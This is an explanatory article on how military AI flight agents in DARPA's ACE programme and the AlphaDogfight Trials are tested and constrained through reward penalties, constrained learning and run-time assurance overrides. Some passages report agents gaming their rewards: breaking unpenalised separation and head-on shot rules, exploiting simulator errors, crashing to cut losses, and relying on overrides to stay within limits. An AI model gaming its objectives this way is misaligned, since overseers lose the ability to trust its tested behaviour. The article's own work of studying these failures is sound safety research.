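# Testing military AI agents against safety and weapons-engagement rules without formal verification

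## The rules, the agents and the meaning of formal verification

In April 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced that AI agents had flown an F-16 fighter in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. An agent here is software that chooses an aircraft's actions from moment to moment. The flights took place over Edwards Air Force Base in California in 2023 as part of the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presented them as the first of their kind. DARPA stated that ACE had trained and tested its agents against a list of rules "in advance of formal verification methods". Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system obeys a rule. Nobody had such a proof for these agents, so the case for their safety depended on tests.

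Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reproduced DARPA's list. The safety items were flight-envelope protection (keeping the aircraft within the speeds, heights, angles and loads at which it flies safely) and avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft. The "ethical requirements" were combat training rules (peacetime limits for mock combat), weapons engagement zones (regions in which a weapon can hit its target) and clear avenues of fire (lines of fire with no friendly or protected object in them).

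Most of these rules are only loosely ethical. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which governs mock combat, training rules are peacetime standards whose violation endangers flight safety. A weapons engagement zone is geometric. Only the requirement for a clear avenue of fire concerns who besides the target might be hit. It is more useful to sort the rules by what goes wrong when an agent breaks one: the aircraft leaves its envelope, hits something, or shoots when it should not.

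### Envelope, collision, engagement

Envelope limits protect the aircraft from control inputs that would push it beyond what it can safely do. The two that matter most in a dogfight are the limits on angle of attack and load factor. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and beyond a certain value the wing stalls. Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g, with level flight at 1 g. Too much of it damages the airframe or makes a pilot black out. Scoring an agent on these limits is more complicated with the F-16, because the aircraft is unstable by design and needs a computer to keep it flying. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) repeats the saying that pilots do not fly the F-16 directly but send requests to its flight control system. ACE agents used the same stick, rudder and throttle inputs as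 pilots. On a standard F-16, the flight control system caps angle of attack and load factor whatever the request, so an agent's clean record on those limits is partly due to that system.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an older precedent for collision avoidance. It takes over a fighter that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. It works from known rules, and Defense News cites it as an example of the predictable tasks to which the military had confined autonomy before ACE. Even in such a system, one safety rule can interfere with another. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) simulates a flight from 3,500 metres in which the recovery system commands a nearly continuous, full-strength pull-up, and the limits on angle of attack and load factor reduce that command. The simulated jet still stayed above its minimum height.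 But a tester who checks those limits and ground clearance in separate runs learns little about the seconds in which they conflict.

Three sets of rules govern shooting. Training rules apply to peacetime practice. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, and within what limits, its forces may start or continue fighting the forces they meet. The law of armed conflict rests on custom and on treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, and it binds states regardless of what their commanders order. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Rules of engagement may be stricter than that law but not looser.

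Success with training rules does not carry over to the other two. One training rule forbids gunshots from near head-on, a position from which two jets can easily collide. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on a simulated tournament in 2020, quotes an F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger", who had just lost five dogfights out of five to an agent. Banger said that in a real war he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at the enemy. So an agent that obeys the training rule has shown that it can keep to a geometric limit, which its operators might want to switch off in combat, but not that it can keep to orders on whom to attack.

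### Turning a rule into a score

A program can score a rule once someone has written it as an inequality on measured quantities. Take two aircraft. Let d be the straight-line distance between them, h the agent's height above the ground, and A the aspect angle, measured at the target between its tail and the line to the attacker, so that 0° is dead astern and 180° is head-on. Three of the Air Force's training rules then become:

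- separation: d ≥ 500 ft at every moment;
- gunshot angle: no firing while A > 135° and d < 9,000 ft;
- floor: h ≥ 5,000 ft throughout any fight with unrestricted manoeuvring.

Simulators usually represent the floor as a "hard deck", an imaginary ground, and count an aircraft that goes below it as having crashed. The hard deck was at 1,000 ft in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the 2020 tournament that DARPA ran as a prelude to ACE. Pope, Ide and colleagues, whose agent came second, give this figure in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

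The simulator logs d, A and h many times a second, and a simple program then finds the smallest d and the smallest h of the engagement and compares them with the limits. The margin is more informative than the pass or fail result, since an agent that never comes closer than 510 ft passes just like one that stays 3,000 ft away. If the logging rate is too low, the log can miss a brief breach. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get 1,760 ft closer each second, so at ten readings a second they move 176 ft relative to each other between readings, about a third of the distance limit.

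The Air Force already scores human pilots in a similar way. In live gunnery against towed targets, a pilot commits a foul by firing within 1,000 ft of the target or flying within 800 ft of it.

Someone still has to choose which inequality represents each rule. The 500 ft minimum rises to 1,000 ft at night, in bad weather or around bombers and tankers, and to 1,500 ft in certain night exercises. Aviation Week gives the limit on gunshot angle as 135 degrees, without the 9,000 ft condition. An agent could pass one version of a rule and fail another on the same flight.

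Someone also has to decide which rules to score. AlphaDogfight had a hard deck but neither the 500 ft bubble nor the 135-degree limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the two missing rules. The scoring encouraged this. The tournament had no bullets, and an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was in its weapons engagement zone, which Pope and colleagues define as the points between 500 and 3,000 ft away inside a cone of 2° aperture around the nose. Damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet. It rose from zero at 3,000 ft to its maximum at 500 ft, the edge of the bubble that the training rules tell pilots to stay out of.

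"Engagement zone" has a second military meaning, which requires a different test. The Canadian Forces' *Glossary* defines a fighter engagement zone as a part of the defended airspace in which fighters are free to identify other aircraft and, if necessary, engage them. Whether a fighter may shoot in a given part of the airspace therefore depends on a commander's map, rather than on the range and angle that determine whether a shot can hit.

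### What the aircraft cannot measure

The rule requiring a clear avenue of fire can be written as geometry, but checking it depends on a complete list of nearby aircraft. For live missile firings, the Air Force requires that no aircraft be ahead of the shooter's wing line and inside the missile's footprint while the shooter's weapons are armed. If F is that forbidden region, the rule is that every other aircraft must be outside F. A program can check this quickly for each aircraft on its list. If an airliner inside F is missing from the list, the program will still report a clear avenue of fire as long as every listed aircraft is outside F.

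ACE avoided the problem by supplying the list. According to Search, the agent did not have to find its opponent with sensors because the system gave it the opponent's data directly, in what may be fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors can deliver megabits of data a second, which software has to interpret before any rule can be applied. They also make errors. Radar warning receivers report threats that do not exist, and infrared cameras lose targets against a sky of similar temperature. Navigation errors affect even the 500 ft bubble. A jet that loses GPS falls back on inertial navigation, which Search says often drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. At that rate, the jet's estimated position is off by 500 ft after about six minutes, and any separation computed from reported positions is wrong by as much.

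"Valid target" is harder still, because it depends on whose aircraft it is, whether its crew has shown hostile intent or surrendered, and what the day's orders allow, rather than on position or speed. Good sensors are not enough to establish these facts. JSTARS, a large American radar aircraft that tracked targets on the ground, had no means of its own to identify them, and Air Force rules required every identification to come from another source. In missile practice, the permission to shoot is a radio call, "Hostile, cleared to fire", which a supervising airman gives after checking all the safety conditions. A tester can score whether the agent fired before that call, but the airman still makes the judgement behind it.

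ACE's design allows for the same division. In DARPA's own programme summary, *ACE*, the autonomous system handles manoeuvre and a human may select the targets and weapons. That is a sensible way to build a test programme, but good results on manoeuvre provide no evidence about target choice. Some training rules are also hard to formalise. Pilots must call "knock it off" and stop the fight when "a dangerous situation is developing", a condition that nobody has expressed as an inequality.

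### How trial and error makes an agent

Most agents in this field are trained with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the simulator that Pope and colleagues used, the agent received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft fifty times per simulated second, without sensor noise, and responded with settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. At each step, a flight model calculated how the aircraft moved, and the environment returned a reward for any damage done. A training algorithm then adjusted the agent so that actions followed by high reward became more likely.

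An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into a 2° cone, so at first it has almost no reward to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for useful intermediate behaviour, which is called reward shaping. Then they run the training loop for a very long time. Heron Systems, the small company whose agent won AlphaDogfight, trained it on at least four billion examples.

This process represents a rule only as a number. Suppose breaching the 500 ft bubble deducts 10 points and the shot it makes possible adds 15. An agent that maximises its total will learn to break the rule. A larger penalty makes breaches rarer, but only in the kinds of situation that came up in training.

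Training produces a very large table of numbers, the weights of a neural network. Each of the networks that Pope and colleagues trained had a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, so each input added 12,288 weights. Their agent used three such networks for different phases of a fight and a fourth policy to choose among them. The code that runs all this is short and readable. It repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, and it contains no line such as "below 5,000 ft, climb". Whether the agent climbs at 5,000 ft depends on the combined effect of thousands of weights, and the practical way to find out is to feed it that situation and look at the output.

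With rule-based software such as Auto GCAS, an engineer can trace a decision back to the instruction that caused it, and aviation authorities have relied on this. In the Air Force's own account of the ACE flights, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) writes that machine learning had been "historically prohibited due to high risk and lack of independent control".

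### Proof of every case, test of some

In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the agent, the aircraft and its surroundings, and states a property such as "for every starting state in the set S, and at every later moment, d ≥ 500 ft". A proof then establishes that the property holds without exception in the model, which reading the code cannot show.

Testers pick some starting states, run each one and check the log. Describing two aircraft takes twelve numbers, three for each aircraft's position and three for its velocity. Trying ten values of each number means running a trillion starting states, and all the values in between remain untested. A proof covers every starting state at once, much as algebra shows that the square of a number is never negative without squaring any particular number.

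A formal proof is about a model of the system, so it holds only under that model's assumptions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which is about safety proofs for learning agents, includes an example with two aircraft on converging paths. They have to be at least 500 metres apart in altitude when they meet, 40 seconds after the start. To make the mathematics manageable, the example puts both aircraft in one vertical plane and gives each a known, constant horizontal speed. Under those assumptions a proof can cover infinitely many encounters, but it doesn't cover an intruder that turns left, because the turn takes it out of the vertical plane.

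A test result is easily mistaken for a proof. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives a guarantee against collision from a simple model of how an aircraft moves. It then applies the method to a detailed simulation of the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the ACE flights, with a learned agent as the main controller. The method worked there too, once its designers had tuned it to stop the simulated jet from breaking other limits. The paper describes this as guaranteeing safety "even in a high-fidelity simulation", but the theorem covers only the simple model, so the success in the detailed simulation is an encouraging test result rather than a proof.

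Proof and testing both require a rule written in quantities that the model contains. For example, someone must define "valid target" in those terms before anyone can prove that an agent attacks only valid targets or a program can score whether it does.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

Without a proof, developers order their tests so that mistakes turn up where they do the least harm. Search describes how ACE teams began with software in the loop, where the agent, the aircraft and the opponent are all programs. This is the only stage where running billions of fights is practical. The teams then moved to hardware in the loop, where the agent runs with the real flight equipment in a simulated outside world. This exposes delays and faulty connections that a pure simulation leaves out. Live flight was the last stage. The build-up took months of planning across dozens of organisations, and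 Search adds that teams often gave up exploring other algorithms to keep to the schedule.

In the first live flights, in December 2022, a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped a planned intermediate stage with subscale aircraft, which saved a year or more according to the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he called normal. Because of such differences, a good score in the simulator cannot replace a flight.

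By July 2026 AI agents were flying a more ordinary F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under a successor project called VENOM. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that lets the pilot go from AI to human control by flipping a switch, and pilots remain in the cockpit to monitor the agents. The next stage is flight with nobody on board, which the Air Force intends for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters built to accompany crewed ones. These have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so somebody at a distance, or a separate mechanism on the aircraft, has to notice that the agent is about to break a rule and take over in time.

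## Training and scoring agents in simulated air combat

Most of the work of getting an agent to follow a rule happens before it flies. A simulated crash does no real damage, so an agent can break a rule thousands of times while it learns. Developers can subtract points for each breach, end the simulated fight when a breach occurs, cap the average number of breaches, or use a separate program to block actions that would break the rule. They often combine these methods.

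### Putting a price on a breach

Suppose an agent scores +1 for winning a dogfight and −5 for breaking the 500 ft separation rule. A certain manoeuvre would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points and its chance of a breach by 1 point. On average, the manoeuvre changes the agent's score by

0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.05,

so training makes the manoeuvre more likely. With a penalty of −20 the change is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and training makes it less likely. The break-even penalty is 10, the gain in win probability divided by the added risk.

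A penalty therefore discourages breaking the rule but does not forbid it. Even with a penalty of −20, a manoeuvre that adds the same 10 points of win probability for only 0.1 points of risk is worth 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08. The designer cannot keep raising the penalty, because any close fight carries some risk and at some point the expected penalty outweighs the reward for fighting. Greco (2026), in the master's thesis *ACE - Autonomous Combat Environment* (no relation to DARPA's programme), warns that badly structured rewards can produce "safe orbiting" in place of combat. A very large penalty can easily have this effect.

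Pope and colleagues penalised their agent, which came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials, by up to 4 points per step for flying low. The penalty rose smoothly from almost nothing at 1,500 ft to 2 points at 1,300 ft and nearly 4 at 1,200 ft, so it took effect well before the agent reached the hard deck at 1,000 ft. Another penalty, of up to 2 points, discouraged the agent from getting too close to an opponent it was chasing, but only one of the three networks that flew the aircraft had this term in its reward. The other two specialised in shooting, and nothing in their reward depended on the side from which they approached. They learned to attack from every direction, including head-on, a shot that training rules forbid.

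The penalty for flying low worked well but not perfectly. Pope and colleagues tested 13 successive versions of the agent in 300 dogfights each, and the agent lost 30 of the 3,900 dogfights by hitting the hard deck. The worst version hit it 7 times. The version they entered in the tournament never hit it in testing, while the same agent with one day less training hit it 3 times, a difference small enough to be luck.

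### Ending the fight and capping the breaches

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft that went through the hard deck lost the fight immediately. Ending a simulated run at the first breach takes away whatever the agent would have earned in the rest of it, which deters the agent only if those earnings would have been positive. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, had agents balance a pendulum and ended the run when it tipped too far. The original reward was zero for perfect balance and negative for anything else, so an agent that balanced badly could lose fewer points by letting the pendulum fall at once than by continuing. The researchers added 5 points to every step to make keeping it upright worthwhile. Similarly, a dogfighting agent that loses points for every second an opponent sits behind it can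 lose fewer by flying into the ground, unless the crash penalty is larger than what it would lose in the rest of the fight.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the rule out of the reward altogether. The agent has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks the rule at that step and 0 if it does not. E is the average over many fights, and d is the number of breaches the designer will tolerate per fight. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later events count for less, sometimes far less. Pope and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their unconstrained training, at 50 steps a second, so a crash ten seconds ahead carried less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

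A common solution is to turn the constraint back into a penalty and let the training program set its size. The program raises the penalty while breaches exceed d and lowers it when they fall below d. The designer then chooses d, the acceptable breach rate, which is easier to defend than a choice between penalties of −5 and −20.

The weakness of the constraint is that it limits only an expected value, E. With d = 0.01, at most one breach per fight and no discounting, an agent that breaks the rule in one fight in a hundred meets the constraint, even if those are all the fights that start low with the nose down. Researchers have worked on this problem. The methods cited in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) range from Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) to a 2024 method that aims to satisfy the constraint in each state with high probability. But *Safety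 Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that a constrained agent may still have to break the rule during training to learn it. That rules out training this way on a real aircraft.

### Training under an override

The remaining method, run-time assurance, does prevent breaches during training, as long as the model behind it is right. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would lead to a breach. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses a strict version. The learner controls the angle of attack and throttle of a simulated hypersonic vehicle and can only choose among actions already known to be safe, so the limits hold whatever the reward is.

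However, an agent protected in this way never experiences a breach, so it may learn to fly in a way that is safe only while the override is running. To measure this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups. The ten agents in each set-up had different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. The tasks were the pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with speed limits that tightened as the spacecraft approached. In some set-ups the agent lost points whenever the override stepped in. After training, every agent did its task 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

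The table gives the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one type of override.

| Task | Points off when the override stepped in? | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, 2D | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, 3D | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

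Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on the override. In two-dimensional docking without the penalty, success fell from 92% to 34% when they switched the override off. In three dimensions with the penalty, switching it off made no real difference. Even among agents trained in the same set-up and differing only in random seed, some became dependent and others did not. A developer therefore cannot infer from the training method that a particular agent is independent, and has to test that agent in the simulator with the override off.

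Success rates can also fail to show that agents depend on the override. With another type of override, agents trained on two-dimensional docking without the penalty appeared to be independent because they docked in 85% of runs with the override and 83% without it. But with the override off, they broke the speed limits in an average of 155 steps out of 230. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs and broke the limits in about one step out of 700. The agents trained without the penalty had learned to dock but relied on the override to keep them within the speed limits.

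The agents that did worst had learned from the override's actions as if they had chosen those actions themselves. In the pendulum task, those trained with PPO lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps once the override was off. Across all the experiments, the agents that most consistently did well had trained with a penalty for breaches and no override. Agents trained with both came next, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend that combination where training itself must be safe.

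None of these tasks involved an aircraft, and agents trained with the other learning algorithm, SAC, hardly ever learned to dock in two dimensions. Still, this evidence is better than most in the field. When Hamilton and colleagues reran other researchers' comparisons from the original code, they found that in some, the "safe" method had been given easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they corrected for this.

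The F-16's flight control system, which caps angle of attack and load factor, is a kind of override. An agent trained only on a model with that system may have learned to pull the stick all the way back and let the system hold the limit. This habit is harmless on an F-16 but could be fatal on an aircraft without such a limiter.

An agent's dependence on the override matters only if the override might be absent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume it will always be present. They trained agents to fly a small drone with the override active, and subtracted points in proportion to the square of each correction it made. A correction comes before a breach, and its size reflects how unsafe the proposed action was, so the agent gets an earlier and more precise signal than it would from a penalty for breaches. They also started every run from a state in which the override could keep the drone safe.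 Training then involved no breaches, and the finished agents flew better under the override than agents that had never trained with it. They accept that such an agent may fly badly without the override, because their design always keeps it active.

Other work suggests that an override need not make the combined system perform worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, an agent protected by an override can perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The agent needs no information about the limits, so even an optimal agent may depend entirely on the override to stay within them.

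In practice, agents often learn faster too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose agent needed heavy correction early in training and much less later. The agent may have learned the limits for itself, but only a run with the override off could show that. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the override from agents that had to control a machine with as few updates as possible. Without it, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor, and the quadrotor strayed about three times as far by one measure. The experimenters also removed the penalty for triggering the override, so the result does not show which of the two had helped.

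An agent can also work against its override, making the aircraft oscillate as the agent pushes it towards the limit and the override pushes it back. The risk is greatest with a learner that corrects any difference between the commanded and actual motion, since every intervention creates such a difference. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone controller that excludes the override's share of the difference from what the learner tries to correct. After 130 million training steps, the simulated drone followed its commands accurately inside the envelope and less accurately when the override had to hold the pitch or bank limit. The published test covers one flight scenario.

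### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The largest public test of agents in simulated air combat is still the one DARPA held in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether a learning program could dogfight at all. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe it from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. The simulation ran much faster than real time. DARPA picked eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies.

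APL also supplied opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Others followed scripts, such as braking suddenly when an enemy closed in from behind. The best had learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against earlier copies of itself. When the agent wins often enough, the system adds a new copy to the store of opponents. APL's system rated the stored agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and picked strong opponents more often than weak ones. Training against a mix of opponents keeps an agent from learning tricks that work against only one.

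Heron Systems, the eventual winner, built a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, and trained its champion against them for about five weeks. Aviation Week reports that the agent fought billions of dogfights and gained the equivalent of 30 years of flying experience. Both figures far exceed the practice any pilot gets, but they are hard to reconcile, because 30 years is slightly under a billion seconds and each dogfight would have lasted less than a second. The billions are probably single training examples, of which a dogfight contains many.

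At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents could barely fly. By the second, in January 2020, pilots recognised basic fighter manoeuvres. The final, on 18–20 August 2020, was broadcast online because of the pandemic. In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. Heron's developers credited the win to their agent's smooth control. It adjusted the controls about ten times a second, whereas many rivals seemed to do so fifty times, and it kept the aircraft's nose on the target more steadily.

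Heron's agent then fought Banger, the F-16 instructor, five times from neutral starting positions and won every fight. It scored most of its kills within moments of the merge, when the two jets first pass each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes with hard climbing and diving turns but still lost. The match lasted ten minutes. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5-0.

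Several conditions were artificial, and most of them favoured the agent. It had perfect information about both aircraft. Banger used a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, but did not have to endure g-forces. Instead of a gun, each side had the cone-shaped engagement zone, 3,000 ft long and 1 degree wide according to Aviation Week. The 2 degrees that Pope and colleagues give is presumably the full width of the cone rather than the angle from its centre line. No agent had to decide when to pull a trigger. Heron's lead developer said that data for learning that decision is "really sparse".

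Both sides routinely broke the unenforced 500 ft and 135-degree limits, which probably also affected the score. Banger had spent years learning to keep to them and said that the agent would exploit a pilot's reluctance to risk a collision or take a high-angle shot. The 5–0 result therefore partly reflects the pilot's trained habit of keeping to these limits, which the agent never had. It shows superhuman aim and manoeuvre under the tournament's rules, but not how the agent would fly under real training rules.

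Unlike breaking the other two rules, going below the hard deck, or minimum altitude, lost the fight. Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost 50% of defensive situations in earlier trials, and the developers made eliminating these crashes their main aim for the final. In the fifth fight Banger took the agent down to the minimum altitude, apparently to exploit the old weakness, and the agent stayed above it. One fight is weak evidence that the fault had gone. Even so, Heron trained hard on the rule that carried a penalty, while neither side kept the two that carried none.

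DARPA's next simulations were more demanding. In February 2021, two friendly F-16s fought a single enemy, with a short-range gun and a missile for longer shots. Johns Hopkins APL announced this in April and said its simulator for the next phase would include "safety considerations". In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, the programme's manager, Javorsek (2021), still listed validation, verification and safety among the open challenges.

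### More realism, less reliable learning

Later training environments suggest that the 2020 success depended partly on heavy computing and a well-defined game. Greco built two sets of simulations, one with simplified motion and one with JSBSim's full flight dynamics. In the simplified set, agents learned reliably when the rewards were well designed. With realistic dynamics, varied starting positions and an opponent that fought back, they oscillated more and became sensitive to small details of the reward. Greco's JSBSim environment can also pass each command through envelope protection before the aircraft responds. When it does, the absence of envelope violations is a result of the agent and the filter together.

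In 2025, Search reported worse results with an F-16 model that had to fly down a tunnel 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide. Touching a wall ended the run. The rewards for passing markers rose from 100 to 38,000 points, yet agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the end only some of the time. With denser sensor data they never reached it, while a very simple hand-written controller did so reliably. This was one person's week-long study, so it is weak evidence of what a funded team could achieve, but it shows how far an agent can be from the standard that aviation demands. Search quotes Air Force test guidance that rates a one-in-ten chance of a mishap as high, one in ten thousand as medium and one in ten million as negligible. A 90% success rate, respectable for many machine-learning products, would therefore count as high risk.

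Search then turned the tunnel into a small mission in which the aircraft had to avoid enemy missile zones. An ordinary autopilot flew the mission reliably when its list of zones was correct. When the list was out of date and the sensors missed the change, the aircraft flew into a zone. No reward or penalty would have helped, because the fault was in the data.

Older rule-based systems have their best reputation in ground-collision avoidance, and developers have begun to try machine learning there as well. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a Turkish jet trainer. The agent controls the ailerons and elevator and receives the terrain ahead as a 16-by-16 grid of distances, calculated from a digital map. A program generated the training cases by searching for positions from which the jet would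 hit the ground, varying the nose and bank angles in steps of 6 degrees. While the grid shows a possible collision within ten seconds, avoiding it takes priority over level flight.

This agent loses 250 points for hitting the ground, as many as it can earn for a perfect run. It also loses 250 for exceeding the limit of −2 g. The scoring therefore treats a crash as no worse than pushing the nose down too hard, which is odd for a system meant to prevent crashes. This may never matter, since pulling up produces positive g, but a tester would want to know what the agent does when only a push over a ridge would save the aircraft. The published evidence, which consists of graphs of one rescue and the approval of the company's own experts, doesn't show this. Sevgili and colleagues give no failure rate and no side-by-side test against a conventional system, so their claim that AI makes collision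 avoidance more reliable has little support so far.

### What a simulator score can show

A simulator score measures an agent's performance only for the opponents, starting positions and model of the world used in the test. Within those limits, testers can use scores to rank two versions of an agent, see how often each breaks a rule and find common faults, such as Heron's trouble with the hard deck, before anyone builds hardware, but finding rare faults takes a deliberate search.

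Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At fifty decisions a second, these differences built up enough to reverse the results of some fights, in both directions. The team got round the problem by rounding the agent's inputs and outputs. Changes made to help with training can also affect how an agent fights. While training the shooting networks, the same team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and provide more examples of shooting. They suspect that this led their agent to favour a good position for later over immediate damage, which put it at a disadvantage in the final against Heron.

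Training can also teach an agent to rely on errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulated jet loses 200 ft less height than the real one when pulling out of a dive. An agent that escapes by diving and levels off at 1,100 ft stays above a 1,000 ft hard deck in the simulator, but the same manoeuvre in the real jet would take it down to 900 ft. If low escapes win fights, training pushes the agent towards the manoeuvre that the simulator makes too easy. The agent also learns to avoid situations where the simulator's errors work against it, so on balance its score will tend to be too high.

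Learning systems have a long record of surprising their developers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. In one group of cases, the systems broke the intended constraints of their training environments and did things their developers had thought impossible. This requires no intent, because the program tries many things, keeps whatever scores well, and cannot distinguish a clever manoeuvre from a software fault.

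Flaws in the reward and flaws in the physics have different symptoms, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the faults that developers should look for. When the reward is flawed, it keeps rising while the measures that people care about do not improve. The textbook recommends logging those measures separately. In air combat, they would include the smallest separation and the lowest height in each fight, whether or not the reward depends on them. A log like this from the AlphaDogfight Trials could have been used to count how often the behavior described as happening "routinely" occurred.

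When the simulator's physics is at fault, the agent does something that no real aircraft could do, and the textbook suggests checking whether a simple scripted controller can reproduce it. This works well for obvious errors, such as a jet that turns on the spot. It works less well for subtle ones, because pulling out of a dive in 200 ft less than a real jet would need looks like good flying. Running the agent in a second simulator with an independent flight model might expose the error, unless both models rely on the same faulty data. Otherwise the error stays hidden until someone flies the manoeuvre in a real aircraft, preferably high enough to leave a safety margin.

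## Run-time limits that override the agent

An agent trained in an imperfect simulator can learn behaviors that are harmless in simulation but dangerous in flight, and nobody can list these behaviors in advance. Testers therefore equip the aircraft with run-time assurance, which overrides the agent when the aircraft nears a limit. The override can be far simpler than the agent, and engineers can test it separately before any agent flies.

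### What the override has to get right

A tester cannot check what an agent does in every situation, but can show that an override keeps the aircraft above 5,000 ft by checking only that the override reacts in time and that its recovery manoeuvre works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that the override works the same way whatever is flying the aircraft, so a team can retrain the agent without verifying the override again.

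Kerianne Hobbs, the tutorial's lead author, works on safe autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports her view that methods for verifying new autonomous systems typically arrive about a decade after the systems do. Hobbs hopes run-time assurance will be a stopgap.

The hard part is reacting in time. The tutorial gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 miles per hour (about 45 m/s) and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that distance is about 125 metres, so an override has to start braking at least 125 metres from the wall.

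The safe set is the set of states from which a recovery still works. It is smaller than the set of states that currently obey the rule, and an override has to act at the edge of the safe set. The X-62A's safety trips, Auto GCAS and a recent system called Guardrails locate that edge in different ways and respond differently when the aircraft reaches it.

### Safety trips on the X-62A

The Air Force Test Pilot School has tested experimental flight controls on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that carried the ACE agents, for more than two decades. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a monitor protects the aircraft by comparing its condition with more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot.

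*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists variables that a run-time monitor may watch, including angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, roll rate, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. Limits on these variables keep the aircraft within a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's own, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

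Limits must be set inside the true edge of the envelope because the aircraft takes time to recover after a limit trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, who flew as a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting". For a moment things still seem to be going wrong, and then they slowly improve.

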